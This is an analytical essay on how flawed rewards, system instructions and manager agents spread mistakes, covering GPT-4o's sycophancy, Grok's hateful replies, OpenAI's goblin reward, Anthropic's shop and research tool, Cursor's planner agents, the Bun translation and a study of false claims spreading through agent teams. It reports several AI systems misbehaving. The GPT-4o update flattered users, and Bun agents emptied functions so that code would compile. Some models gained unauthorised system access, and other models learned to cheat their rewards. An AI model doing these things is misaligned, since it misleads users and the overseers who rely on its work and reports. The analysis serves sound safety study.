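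AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. After the April update, ChatGPT not only complimented users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The flaw was in the goal, because the new signal treated a user's approval as a sign that the answer had helped. Even perfect information about how much each user liked each answer would only have made the training better at producing answers that people liked.

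OpenAI's written principles for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy. The company's stated goal was sound, but the scores used in training conflicted with it. NASA had a similar conflict when its managers said that safety came first but gave employees a screensaver that counted down to a launch.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. It was also researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet added that work to its release checks.

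OpenAI then gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The trial relied on ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much people used the model. This was a weak check on a model trained partly on ratings, because answers that win approval by flattery do well in both training and the trial. The health-care score had the same problem when its evaluators compared predicted cost with actual cost.

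The ratings also came too early to show some kinds of harm. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, someone may give a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan, then lose money on the plan a year later.

Only the staff who talked with the model before release raised doubts. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI chose the good test results over these impressions and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call" and said it would block future releases over problems of this kind even when the test results looked good.

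The testers' impressions are easier to interpret in hindsight. OpenAI did not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't judge how strong a warning the unease was at the time. The lack of a test is a clearer fault, because OpenAI already knew about the risk and had a written principle against the behaviour.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its staff watched usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they were sure the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

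OpenAI's second account, published on 2 May, still gave only an early assessment of the cause, so the company had removed the flaw before it fully understood it. The software developer Simon Willison had found the first explanation thin. He welcomed the second, which reminded him of the reports engineers write after an outage, although this fault was in a chatbot's personality (Willison, 2025).

### Old instructions return to Grok

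Grok replies on X when a user mentions its account in a post. xAI explained Grok's failure in a statement on 11 July, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update changed code that prepares posts for the model, which added a set of instructions that xAI had retired. The language model itself did not change.

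xAI attributed the problem to three of the old instructions. One described Grok as unafraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another required it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third required it to reply like a human and be engaging. When a thread contained hatred, Grok's replies tended to repeat and reinforce it, and some praised Hitler.

xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. To find which instructions were responsible, its engineers used ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X that afternoon, 16 hours after the update, and then deleted the old instructions.

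The instructions gave every copy of Grok a flawed goal, to match the user's tone and keep the user engaged even when the post was hateful. They probably reached Grok because of a flawed process model one level up, where the engineers seem to have thought that the retired text was no longer in use. Similarly, three months later, software at Amazon Web Services replaced a new plan with an old one. xAI said that it tests Grok together with its instructions before releasing changes, but it did not explain how this update got through.

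xAI's account may also be incomplete. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, and that the new text allowed Grok to make politically incorrect claims. If this change contributed, part of the flaw was several days old and xAI had introduced it on purpose.

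xAI blamed the retired instructions for making Grok too responsive to users' posts, but Engadget reported that Grok brought up the Nazis in some replies without any prompting. Copying a user's tone does not easily explain those replies. Both sets of instructions may have played a part, and xAI gave no figures that would let outsiders separate their effects.

### How quickly a company can withdraw a mistake

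| Measure | GPT-4o update | Grok instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Up to 500 million weekly ChatGPT users | Everyone who asked for or read Grok's replies on X |
| Time to first harm | Not published; three days at most | Hours; possibly a few days if the holiday change contributed |
| Time to diagnosis | About three days to recognise the behaviour, up to eight for a likely cause | Hours to recognise the behaviour, under four days to explain it |
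| Correction | New instructions after three days, previous model back after five | Replies switched off after 16 hours |

The 500 million figure is OpenAI's and covers all of ChatGPT. We don't know how many people the flattery harmed. Both flaws did harm soon after release, as we would expect when so many people use copies of the same model at once.

Grok's mistake was easier to spot because its replies were public and plainly offensive, and anyone on X could compare several of them. ChatGPT's users mostly saw only their own conversations, and a person who receives unusual praise may simply be pleased. OpenAI could look for a pattern across conversations.

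Each mistake spread widely because it came from a single shared source, which also made it quick to withdraw. OpenAI restored one earlier model, and xAI changed one piece of software. By contrast, a better health-care score could help patients only after their hospitals adopted it, and fixing the DC-10's design fault required work on every aircraft.

A rollback can also work before anyone knows the exact cause. Restoring the earlier GPT-4o removed the whole update, including whichever changes had caused the flattery, whereas the repair in the database story left the false line in the plan. The rollback also removed any improvements in the update, and it could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

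xAI had the simpler choice of switching the feature off for a while. Doing this to ChatGPT would have cut off hundreds of millions of people, many of whom used it for work or for advice about their lives. A high-level controller that many people depend on therefore needs an earlier version to which its operators can return.

Companies can change an instruction faster than they can retrain a model. OpenAI used new instructions as a stopgap on the Sunday night. In the same month as the antisemitic replies, xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, sometimes referred to Elon Musk's views when answering subjective questions. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI quickly added an instruction against this while it was still working on "a fix to the underlying model".

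A quick correction does not help until someone finds the mistake, and several small mistakes can hide one another. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about its coding tool to three separate changes:

| Date | Change | Effect | Withdrawn or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Shorter default reasoning, to reduce waiting | Users found the tool less intelligent | 7 April |
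| 26 March | Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, and the tool became forgetful | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction to keep answers short | Worse code | 20 April |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline with no clear pattern. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first its staff could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Its own tests did not reproduce the problems either. An unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning had hidden the March bug in most sessions where staff might have seen it.

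The instruction to keep answers short is the closest parallel to the Grok instructions. It limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm.

During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider range of tests. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction at once. The company now plans to test every change to these instructions broadly on each model and to release riskier changes gradually.

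### A mistaken reward that lasted through several models

OpenAI took months to trace another mistaken reward, which made its models mention goblins. The habit was harmless in most answers. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) documents the cause in detail.

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the release and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but nobody was especially alarmed.

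The words became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, including a playful one named Nerdy. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many mentions per answer as the rest of ChatGPT.

To find the reason, OpenAI compared answers its models had written during training that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the answers with the words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. The developers had wanted playful language but had unknowingly given high scores to metaphors about creatures.

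As in the GPT-4o update, the goal was flawed, but this mistake spread differently. OpenAI had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality. Because all the personalities shared one model, the training also changed answers without that personality. As mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in the other answers.

The habit could then pass into later models, because developers sometimes use a model's answers as examples when they train it further or train a new one. If those answers mention goblins, the next round of training makes the model more likely to mention them, even where no reward favours it. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the training data for GPT-5.5, along with unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

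The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first counted the words. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who saw the instruction and guessed that GPT-5.5 would mention goblins a lot without it.

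A simple rollback would not have solved this problem. Restoring GPT-5.4's predecessor would have brought back a milder form of the habit, and going back further would have lost several generations of improvements. A rollback easily fixes a central flaw only when a sound version is recent enough to be useful.

The increase was large, and OpenAI measured it easily once someone suggested which words to count. But a single mention of a goblin in an answer looked harmless, and no test score fell. OpenAI could make the first count only because one researcher had noticed something odd.

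Some training mistakes are harder to notice than a strange word. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised Anthropic for a technical error that went unnoticed across three models. The error made the models' written reasoning a less reliable guide to their intentions.

Mistaken rewards can also contribute to serious harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and a mistake in an evaluation's setup had given them internet access.

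According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both said their 2026 incidents came partly from their training environments, the tasks in which models earn rewards. A model can learn to earn a reward by cheating or by doing something harmful. Anthropic said that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour, and that it was fixing or removing the environments that encouraged it.

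## AI agents that manage other AI agents in a shop, a research tool and a software project

People at OpenAI and xAI chose the rewards and instructions that went wrong in 2025. In other projects, an AI agent sets goals for other agents through written commands. Anthropic gave an AI shopkeeper an AI boss, and built a research tool in which one agent directs several others. The coding company Cursor used planner and worker agents to write a web browser and then a database, and an engineer at Anthropic directed dozens of agents at once to translate a large program into another programming language.

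Nearly everything outsiders know about these projects comes from the companies that built them. Anthropic sells the Claude models behind the shop, the research tool and the translation, and Cursor sells coding agents. Both have a reason to present the work as a success, although they describe several mistakes in detail.

### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase of an experiment in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, built the equipment and software. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the model's original instructions, which told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model lost money in the first phase, when employees talked it into selling goods at a loss, especially tungsten cubes.

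For the second phase, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper a manager agent titled chief executive. The manager set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and the shopkeeper had to report to it through a shared message channel. In one message, the manager set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, required its own approval for every financial decision and forbade prices that left a profit margin below 50 per cent. It also miscalculated how far the shop was from the target, giving $12,287.25 when revenue of $2,649.20 left a gap of $12,350.80.

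After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the shopkeeper gave away half as many items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many.

A 20 per cent discount on a $20 item costs the shop $4, while a refund costs it the full $20, so one refund cancels the savings from avoiding five such discounts. The rule about margins applied to prices and didn't limit refunds. Anthropic published how the numbers of discounts and refunds changed but not the amounts of money, so we can't tell whether the shop saved more on discounts than it gave back in refunds. Anthropic thought the shop might have started to make money in spite of its manager.

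The manager's stated goal, profit, was sound. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the manager was also pursuing an unstated goal, and better information about the accounts would not have stopped the refunds.

A deal over onions went wrong for a different reason, a mistaken process model. An employee asked the shop to fix a price in advance for a large order in January. The manager proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the two sides settling any difference from the market price later. American law has banned such contracts for onions since 1958, but neither agent saw a problem. Another employee explained the law, which corrected the mistake, and the manager cancelled the plan before any harm occurred.

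The manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many weaknesses. Such a manager is a poor check on its worker, like the three checkers who shared a briefing. The high approval rate fits this explanation, but most of the requests may have been reasonable. A controlled comparison with managers built on different models would be needed to find out.

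The shopkeeper could also disrupt the level above it. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee convinced the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed one suggestion. The shopkeeper then mistook the vote for one on who should be manager, and announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. The experimenters had to restore the manager.

Anthropic gave more credit to procedures and tools than to the manager. In the first phase, the shopkeeper had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. It now had to check both before answering, which made prices higher and waits longer but more realistic. The inventory system also began to show what the shop had paid for each item. A second worker agent, which designed and sold T-shirts and other branded goods, did well, partly because its job was clearly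 separate from the shopkeeper's.

At the same time, newer models replaced the old one, the shop opened branches in New York and London, and employees grew tired of pressing for deals. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, and they too found ways to get free goods. The figures therefore can't show how much any single change contributed, and the second phase had no clear start date.

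### Vague assignments in a research tool

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature that answers questions by searching the web and a customer's documents. A lead agent studies the question, writes a plan and saves it, because the model loses part of its working text when a task grows too long. It then creates subagents, usually three to five at once, and assigns each a part of the question. When they return their findings, the lead agent either creates more subagents or ends the search. After the search ends, another agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

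At first, Anthropic let the lead agent write short assignments such as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that assignment, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both studied supply chains in 2025. All three had arguably done what the assignment asked. Early agents also created 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and distracted one another with constant updates.

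The lead agent's process model seems to have been at fault. The agent had the whole question and its own plan for dividing it, but each subagent had only a short assignment. If the lead agent had accurately modeled the question and what its subagents knew, it would have told them more and would not have sent 50 of them to find a simple fact.

Anthropic's engineers fixed this one level up, in the instructions to the lead agent. Every assignment now needs an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. In the chip example, the lead agent might tell one subagent to list the causes of the 2021 car-chip shortage and ignore later years, and tell another to cover only 2025. The new instructions also match the effort to the question:

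| Kind of question | Agents | Searches and other tool uses by each |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 | 10 to 15 |
| Complex research | May be more than 10 | Not given |

One poor assignment misleads only the few subagents working on one question. But every copy of the lead agent works from the same instructions, so permission to write short assignments could affect every question that anyone asked. At the time, the lead agent also could not limit the damage partway through, because it had to wait for a whole group of subagents to finish and could not redirect them. The subagents could not share findings with each other either.

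The engineers found many of these faults by watching agents work step by step in a simulation with the same instructions and tools as the real system. People who tried out the tool also found that the agents consistently chose articles written to rank high in search results over better sources further down, such as academic papers. The agents shared this preference, which did not start with the lead agent, so comparing their answers would probably not have exposed it.

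Anthropic tested its early changes on about 20 questions, arguing that small sets are useful because early changes tend to have large effects. The formula used earlier for the company with 500 agents supports this. If a new instruction raises the success rate from 30 to 80 per cent, Anthropic's example, about 8 questions are enough to detect the change. Detecting a rise from 30 to 35 per cent would take about 760. Twenty questions can therefore reveal an instruction that makes a lead agent's work much worse, but not one that makes it slightly worse.

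According to Anthropic, the research tool outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent on the company's internal test. But single agents use about 4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as a chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the tool's gain may therefore have come from using more tokens, so the result does not show that a manager makes workers better.

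### Why Cursor put planners in charge

Cursor's first arrangement had no manager. Agents of equal rank picked tasks from a shared file, and a lock let only one agent edit the file at a time. Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and Lin found that 20 agents did about as much work as two or three. Cursor then replaced the lock with a rule that an edit would fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still avoided the hard parts of the project.

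A second account from early 2026, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the managers Cursor tried next. One planner wrote the whole plan in advance and passed it to another agent to carry out. When new problems came up, some agents kept going in the wrong direction until the next round. Cursor then gave one agent both jobs, and also had it check on workers, review and merge their code, and decide when the project was finished. This agent sometimes stopped for no reason, did the workers' tasks itself or declared the project complete too early. Lin thinks it had too many roles.

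In the final design, planners write no code. The top planner divides the project into tasks and can hand a whole area to a subplanner, which can divide it again. When a worker finishes its task, it sends the planner a report that includes its concerns and any departures from the instructions. These reports solved a problem from the first account, in which planners did not wake up when their tasks were complete.

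With this design, the system ran for a week without human help and saved up to about 1,000 changes an hour. Cursor gave up some checks to reach that speed. When it required every change to be free of errors, one typing mistake could stop the whole system, because agents all left their own tasks to try to fix it. Cursor now lets small errors through and recommends a clean-up before release. It also removed an agent that inspected all the work, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it. Either check might also have caught a planner's mistake.

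### Weak instructions carried out by hundreds of workers

The top planner had instructions of its own, written by people. Lin found that the system amplified any weakness in them, because it spent vastly more time and computing on them than a single coding agent would. The browser had several such weaknesses:

- The instructions asked agents to implement the published standards for web pages, without saying which parts mattered most. Agents went deep into obscure features that few websites use.
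- Cursor assumed that agents would keep the browser reasonably fast. They did so only after it added explicit rules and time limits.
- The instructions asked for a browser built from scratch, but did not say which ready-made components to avoid. Agents used some that they could have written themselves.
- The first version settled on a design that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original description of the project.

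Most of these were flawed goals. An agent with perfect knowledge of the standards would still have built the obscure features, because the instructions gave them the same weight as everything else. The workers did not push back. Lin says models learn in training to follow instructions strictly, "even if they're bad". The F-16 squadrons made up for the gap in their orders because they could see the danger, but Cursor's workers did not know enough about the wider project to see that a feature was unimportant.

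Cursor's engineers recorded every message, action and result, and used their own AI tools to search the records for patterns. In one case, the engineers found that agents were getting in one another's way because so many ran the same command to undo changes. Serious problems usually turned up many times and across many agents, which made them easier to find in the combined records, as in the company with 500 agents.

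The records helped less when nothing looked broken. An agent that uses a ready-made component produces no error message, and Cursor corrected that flaw only in a later run, with a list of forbidden components. That run also split the browser's code into many smaller packages, which left it badly broken, but the agents had it working again within a few days.

In July 2026, Cursor had its old and new systems each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without the original code or internet access (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). Both systems had the same time and the same choice of models, and a hidden set of test questions measured their progress.

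The old system had a fault that Cursor calls split-brain design, in which two planners, unaware of each other, design the same part of the program in different ways. Each planner had a false process model, because its picture of the project left out the other one. Their workers could all carry out their tasks properly and still produce code that clashed. The difference between the systems was clearest when xAI's Grok 4.5 did both the planning and the work:

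| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Cursor stopped it before two hours | Four hours |
| Clashes between agents' changes | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Clashes in the most disputed file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages of code | 54, with three for SQL, the database's query language | 9 |

In the old run, 1,173 agents changed the most disputed file. To prevent this, Cursor told planners to settle design questions themselves and never let two subplanners decide the same one. Planners now record their decisions in shared documents, and a separate agent reconciles any that conflict. Workers may also change code outside their own area if they leave a note explaining why, so they can challenge an earlier decision.

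Cursor also added reviewers. Some saw a worker's full record, some only its output and some only the code, and some ran on different models. Lin reports that no single kind of reviewer caught everything, but that reviewers with different weaknesses worked well together. He suspects they did much to maintain quality, but he reports no separate test of them. In Anthropic's shop, by contrast, the manager and the worker shared a model and missed the same things.

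One of the additions, a folder of notes that Cursor's agents keep for one another, could spread a mistake. Every new agent receives the folder's main page when it starts, so a false note on that page would reach every later agent until someone removed it. Lin calls the early results promising and mentions no such error.

After four hours, the new system had passed between 73 and 85 per cent of the hidden tests, and the old one between 11 and 77 per cent. Every version of the new system eventually passed them all. Cursor changed many things at once, so the comparison can't show which changes helped. Cursor also left out OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which kept going into runaway loops and seemed more sensitive to the exact wording of instructions, so the result covers only models that worked with Cursor's instructions.

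Two of the runs used the same worker model with different planners. Claude Fable 5 used fewer tokens to plan than Claude Opus 4.8, but its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus's workers. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the total costs as $2,234 with Fable and $1,339 with Opus. Brief plans may have left the workers more to figure out, but one run with each planner is too little to tell.

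*Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) dates Lin's article to 20 July and reports that many readers concluded AI had successfully rewritten the program. Cursor published the code from one run and said it looked great at first glance, but admitted it had not examined the code closely. The company also has a commercial interest in the result because it makes the cheap worker model used in both runs.

### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

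Bun is software that runs JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, has worked at Anthropic since the company bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how he translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. He used about 50 workflows, which are scripts that Claude Code uses to direct many agents, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once.

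Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. Claude wrote the results into a guide that every agent followed. Other copies of Claude reviewed the guide, and Sumner read it himself. One agent wrote each piece of translated code, and two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first agent's reasoning.

After a trial on three files, the full run began on all 1,448. About two minutes in, one agent ran a command that sets aside unfinished changes, another ran one that brings them back, and a third ran one that throws them away. In a shared folder, these commands affect every agent's unfinished work. The workflow's instructions were based on a flawed process model in which each agent worked alone. The trial did not expose the flaw, probably because too few agents were working at once. Google's staged release had missed its fault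 in a similar way.

Sumner had Claude add a rule against those commands to the workflow. He later divided the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own folder.

The second mistake was in the goal that every package of code should compile, meaning that the computer can turn it into a program it can run. Agents met Sumner's goal by replacing the functions that caused errors with empty ones, so the code compiled but didn't do its job. Compiling had replaced working code as the goal, much as spending had replaced illness in the health-care score. Agents also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Both habits stopped within a few hours.

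Sumner's policy was to correct the instructions that produced bad code and have the agents redo the work, instead of repairing the code by hand. He could do this only because he spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and reading what they produced.

The finished program passed all of Bun's own tests, which make more than a million checks, but it had 19 known faults that the old version did not have. Sumner's team has since fixed them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a step ran in the test version but was missing from the release version. In another, an agent left a temporary number in place, which cut the number of file names the program could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects reached that limit.

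Sumner doesn't say whether the shared guide caused any of these faults, so individual agents may have introduced them separately. Some lasted because they appeared only in the released version or in very large projects. Willison (2026) found a version of Bun that was not yet generally released in his own copy of Claude Code. That supports Sumner's claim that the new version was already in wide use, but it doesn't verify his account of the mistakes.

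### How quickly people noticed, and what nobody counted

| Flaw | Goal or process model | Reach | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop manager approved refunds too freely | Probably goal | One shopkeeper, more than 800 approvals | Not published |
| Lead research agent wrote vague assignments | Process model | A few subagents for each question, but possibly every question | Not published |
| Browser instructions did not rule out ready-made components | Goal | Hundreds of workers | Cursor corrected it in a later run |
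| Database planners did not know of each other | Process model | 1,173 agents in one file alone | Cursor stopped the run before two hours |
| Bun workflow let agents use commands that affected everyone | Process model | Every agent in the shared folder | First harm after about 2 minutes |
| Bun agents only had to make the code compile | Goal | Up to 64 agents | Gone a few hours after the correction |

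The flaws that made agents interfere with one another caused trouble that the people in charge could see within minutes or hours. The refunds and the ready-made components caused no such interference, since each approval or component looked acceptable by itself. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and three of them have no useful dates.

The shop is also a weak test of how a manager's mistakes spread to many subordinates, because its manager directed only one shopkeeper. The manager's leniency spread because it affected many requests. The software projects, where one instruction governed dozens or hundreds of agents, come closer to the situation that Reason and Leveson describe.

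These accounts cover only mistakes that someone found, and they come from projects where unusually attentive people in charge recorded what the agents did and read the records. Most companies give their agents much less freedom. The Decoder cites a study from late 2025 in which 68 per cent of agents in everyday business use took no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

Nobody in these projects counted the workers' own mistakes in the same way, so we can't say whether a planner's mistake did more damage than a similar mistake by a worker. Bun's 19 faults may include some worker mistakes, but Sumner traced the causes in the code and not in the instructions behind it. To measure the difference, researchers have to put the same error into the planner and the worker in turn and compare the results.

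## Experiments that place the same error in a manager agent and in a worker agent

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim in either the manager or a worker of a small team of agents and counted how many agents came to rely on it. Every agent came to rely on the claim when it started with the manager, but few did when it started with a worker. Other experiments seem to conflict with this result because they find that a manager protects a team against errors. Most of that conflict can be explained by whose errors the manager is catching.

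### One false claim in a small team

The teams ran in six software frameworks for coordinating several agents. In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. In a star, a manager exchanges messages with every worker, but the workers do not read one another's messages. In a mesh, all the agents read one shared conversation.

Xie and colleagues wrote a false claim, a believable but outdated notice that a data source had moved, into one agent's standing instructions and changed nothing else. The agent's goal stayed sound but its process model became false, as with the manager that mistook a live database table for an unused one.

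At each step they counted the agents that had adopted the claim. An agent counted if its output repeated the claim or depended on it, so a programmer agent that loaded data from the wrong address would count even if it never mentioned the move. An agent that mentioned the claim in order to reject it did not count. In the first experiment, the claim started with the agent at the head of the workflow:

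| Framework | Arrangement | Agents | Share relying on the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

In the chains, the claim moved forward one agent at a time. In the stars, the share jumped as soon as the manager adopted the claim and passed it to the workers. The reviewers or testers on the teams did not stop it from spreading. A reviewer at the end of a chain sees only what the earlier agents produced, and much of that work already assumes the claim is true.

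The second experiment used only the two stars. In both, 100 per cent of agents adopted the claim when it started with the manager. When it started with a worker, 15.9 per cent adopted it in CrewAI and 9.7 per cent in LangGraph.

The lower figures are hard to interpret. One agent is 25 per cent of a team of four, so the share could not fall below that if the worker always adopted the claim in its own instructions. Either the workers often ignored the claim, or the percentages count something else, such as runs in which the whole team went wrong. Xie and colleagues do not name the language model that ran the agents or give the number of runs in this comparison, so we can't tell how much chance affected it.

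A third experiment varied when the claim was corrected. Corrections came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work when made at the second step, 2.9 at the fourth, and 3.9 at the sixth. This measure counts work done before the correction, so it would rise even if the agents accepted every correction immediately. The researchers interpreted the rise as growing resistance to correction, but it supports the more modest conclusion that a late correction leaves more work to redo.

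### How the spread model works

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model like those that epidemiologists use for infections. It follows one false claim from round to round:

s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × f_i(t)

f_i(t) = 1 − the product of (1 − β × s_j(t)) over every agent j whose messages agent i reads

- s_i(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t.
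- β (beta) is the chance that one colleague who relies on the claim passes it to a reader in one round.
- δ (delta) is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round, because it forgets the claim, corrects itself or checks the facts.
- f_i(t) is the chance that at least one colleague passes the claim to agent i in that round.

Suppose β is 0.3 and an agent reads output from two colleagues who both rely on the claim. The chance that neither passes it on is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so the agent adopts the claim with probability 0.51. Repeated exposure makes adoption more likely, even if both colleagues got the claim from the same source.

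Whether a claim spreads also depends on who reads whom. The model records this in a grid called A, where the entry in row i and column j is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 otherwise. The spectral radius ρ(A) is the largest absolute value among the grid's eigenvalues. It is roughly the factor by which a quantity eventually multiplies each round if every agent passes all it holds to each of its readers. ρ(A) is 1 for two agents who read each other and 4 for a mesh of five agents, because each agent in the mesh has four readers.

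While few agents hold the claim, its spread multiplies by about 1 − δ + βρ(A) each round. That factor is above 1, and the claim grows, when

βρ(A) > δ

If two agents read each other and β is 0.3, the claim grows when δ is 0.1, because β is greater than δ, and dies out when δ is 0.4.

To test the model, the researchers gave one agent in a team of five a random codeword with no meaning and watched for it in the other agents' output over five rounds. They ran each arrangement 20 times and chose the values of β and δ that fitted best. The values of ρ(A) below follow from the arrangements:

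| Arrangement | β | δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Share of agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98.2% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92.0% |

The curves fitted closely, but this is a weak test because two adjustable parameters were fitted to only four points on each curve. Also, an agent that repeats a meaningless codeword has not adopted a belief.

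The last row shows a limit of the growth condition. In a one-way chain, nothing returns to an agent that has already held it, so ρ(A) is 0 and the condition is not met whenever δ is above 0. Yet the codeword reached 92 per cent of the agents, passing from one to the next without multiplying. The condition can indicate a risk of runaway growth, but a mistake may still travel from one end to the other of a system that does not meet it. The researchers call the condition a heuristic and say it does not guarantee that a deployed system is safe.

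### A manager with 25 workers

For a star we can work out ρ(A) by hand. Let n workers each exchange messages with one manager. If the manager holds an amount m of something and each worker holds w, then after everyone has passed on what they hold, the manager has n × w and each worker has m. We want the proportions that stay the same while both amounts grow by a factor ρ:

ρ × m = n × w and ρ × w = m

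Substituting the second equation into the first gives ρ² = n, so ρ(A) = √n. It also gives m = √n × w, so the manager's weight in the growing pattern is √n times that of any one worker. Because every link in this star runs both ways, the same weights measure how strongly a claim drives growth from each starting point. A claim that starts with the manager therefore drives growth √n times as strongly as one that starts with a worker, or 5 times as strongly when there are 25 workers.

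The growth condition for a star becomes β√n > δ. A claim therefore grows unless agents drop it at least five times as readily as one colleague passes it on with 25 workers, or ten times as readily with 100. Adding workers makes it easier for a claim to take hold even if the agents do not change.

The factor of 5 describes the early stage of growth, before the claim fills the team. The table runs the full model for an invented team with one manager and 25 workers, with β at 0.1 and δ at 0, so nobody ever drops the claim:

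| Round | Agents expected to hold the claim if it starts with the manager | If it starts with one worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

The manager's lead peaks at about four and then shrinks, because in this version all 26 agents end up with the claim no matter where it started.

The real stars had three workers each, so the model predicts a ratio of √3, or about 1.7. The measured ratios, 6.3 and 10.3, were much larger. The model uses the same β for every link, so a worker persuades its manager as easily as the manager persuades a worker. If managers are harder to persuade than workers, a worker's claim would often stop at the manager. That would explain the larger ratios, though the unclear counting described above might explain part of them.

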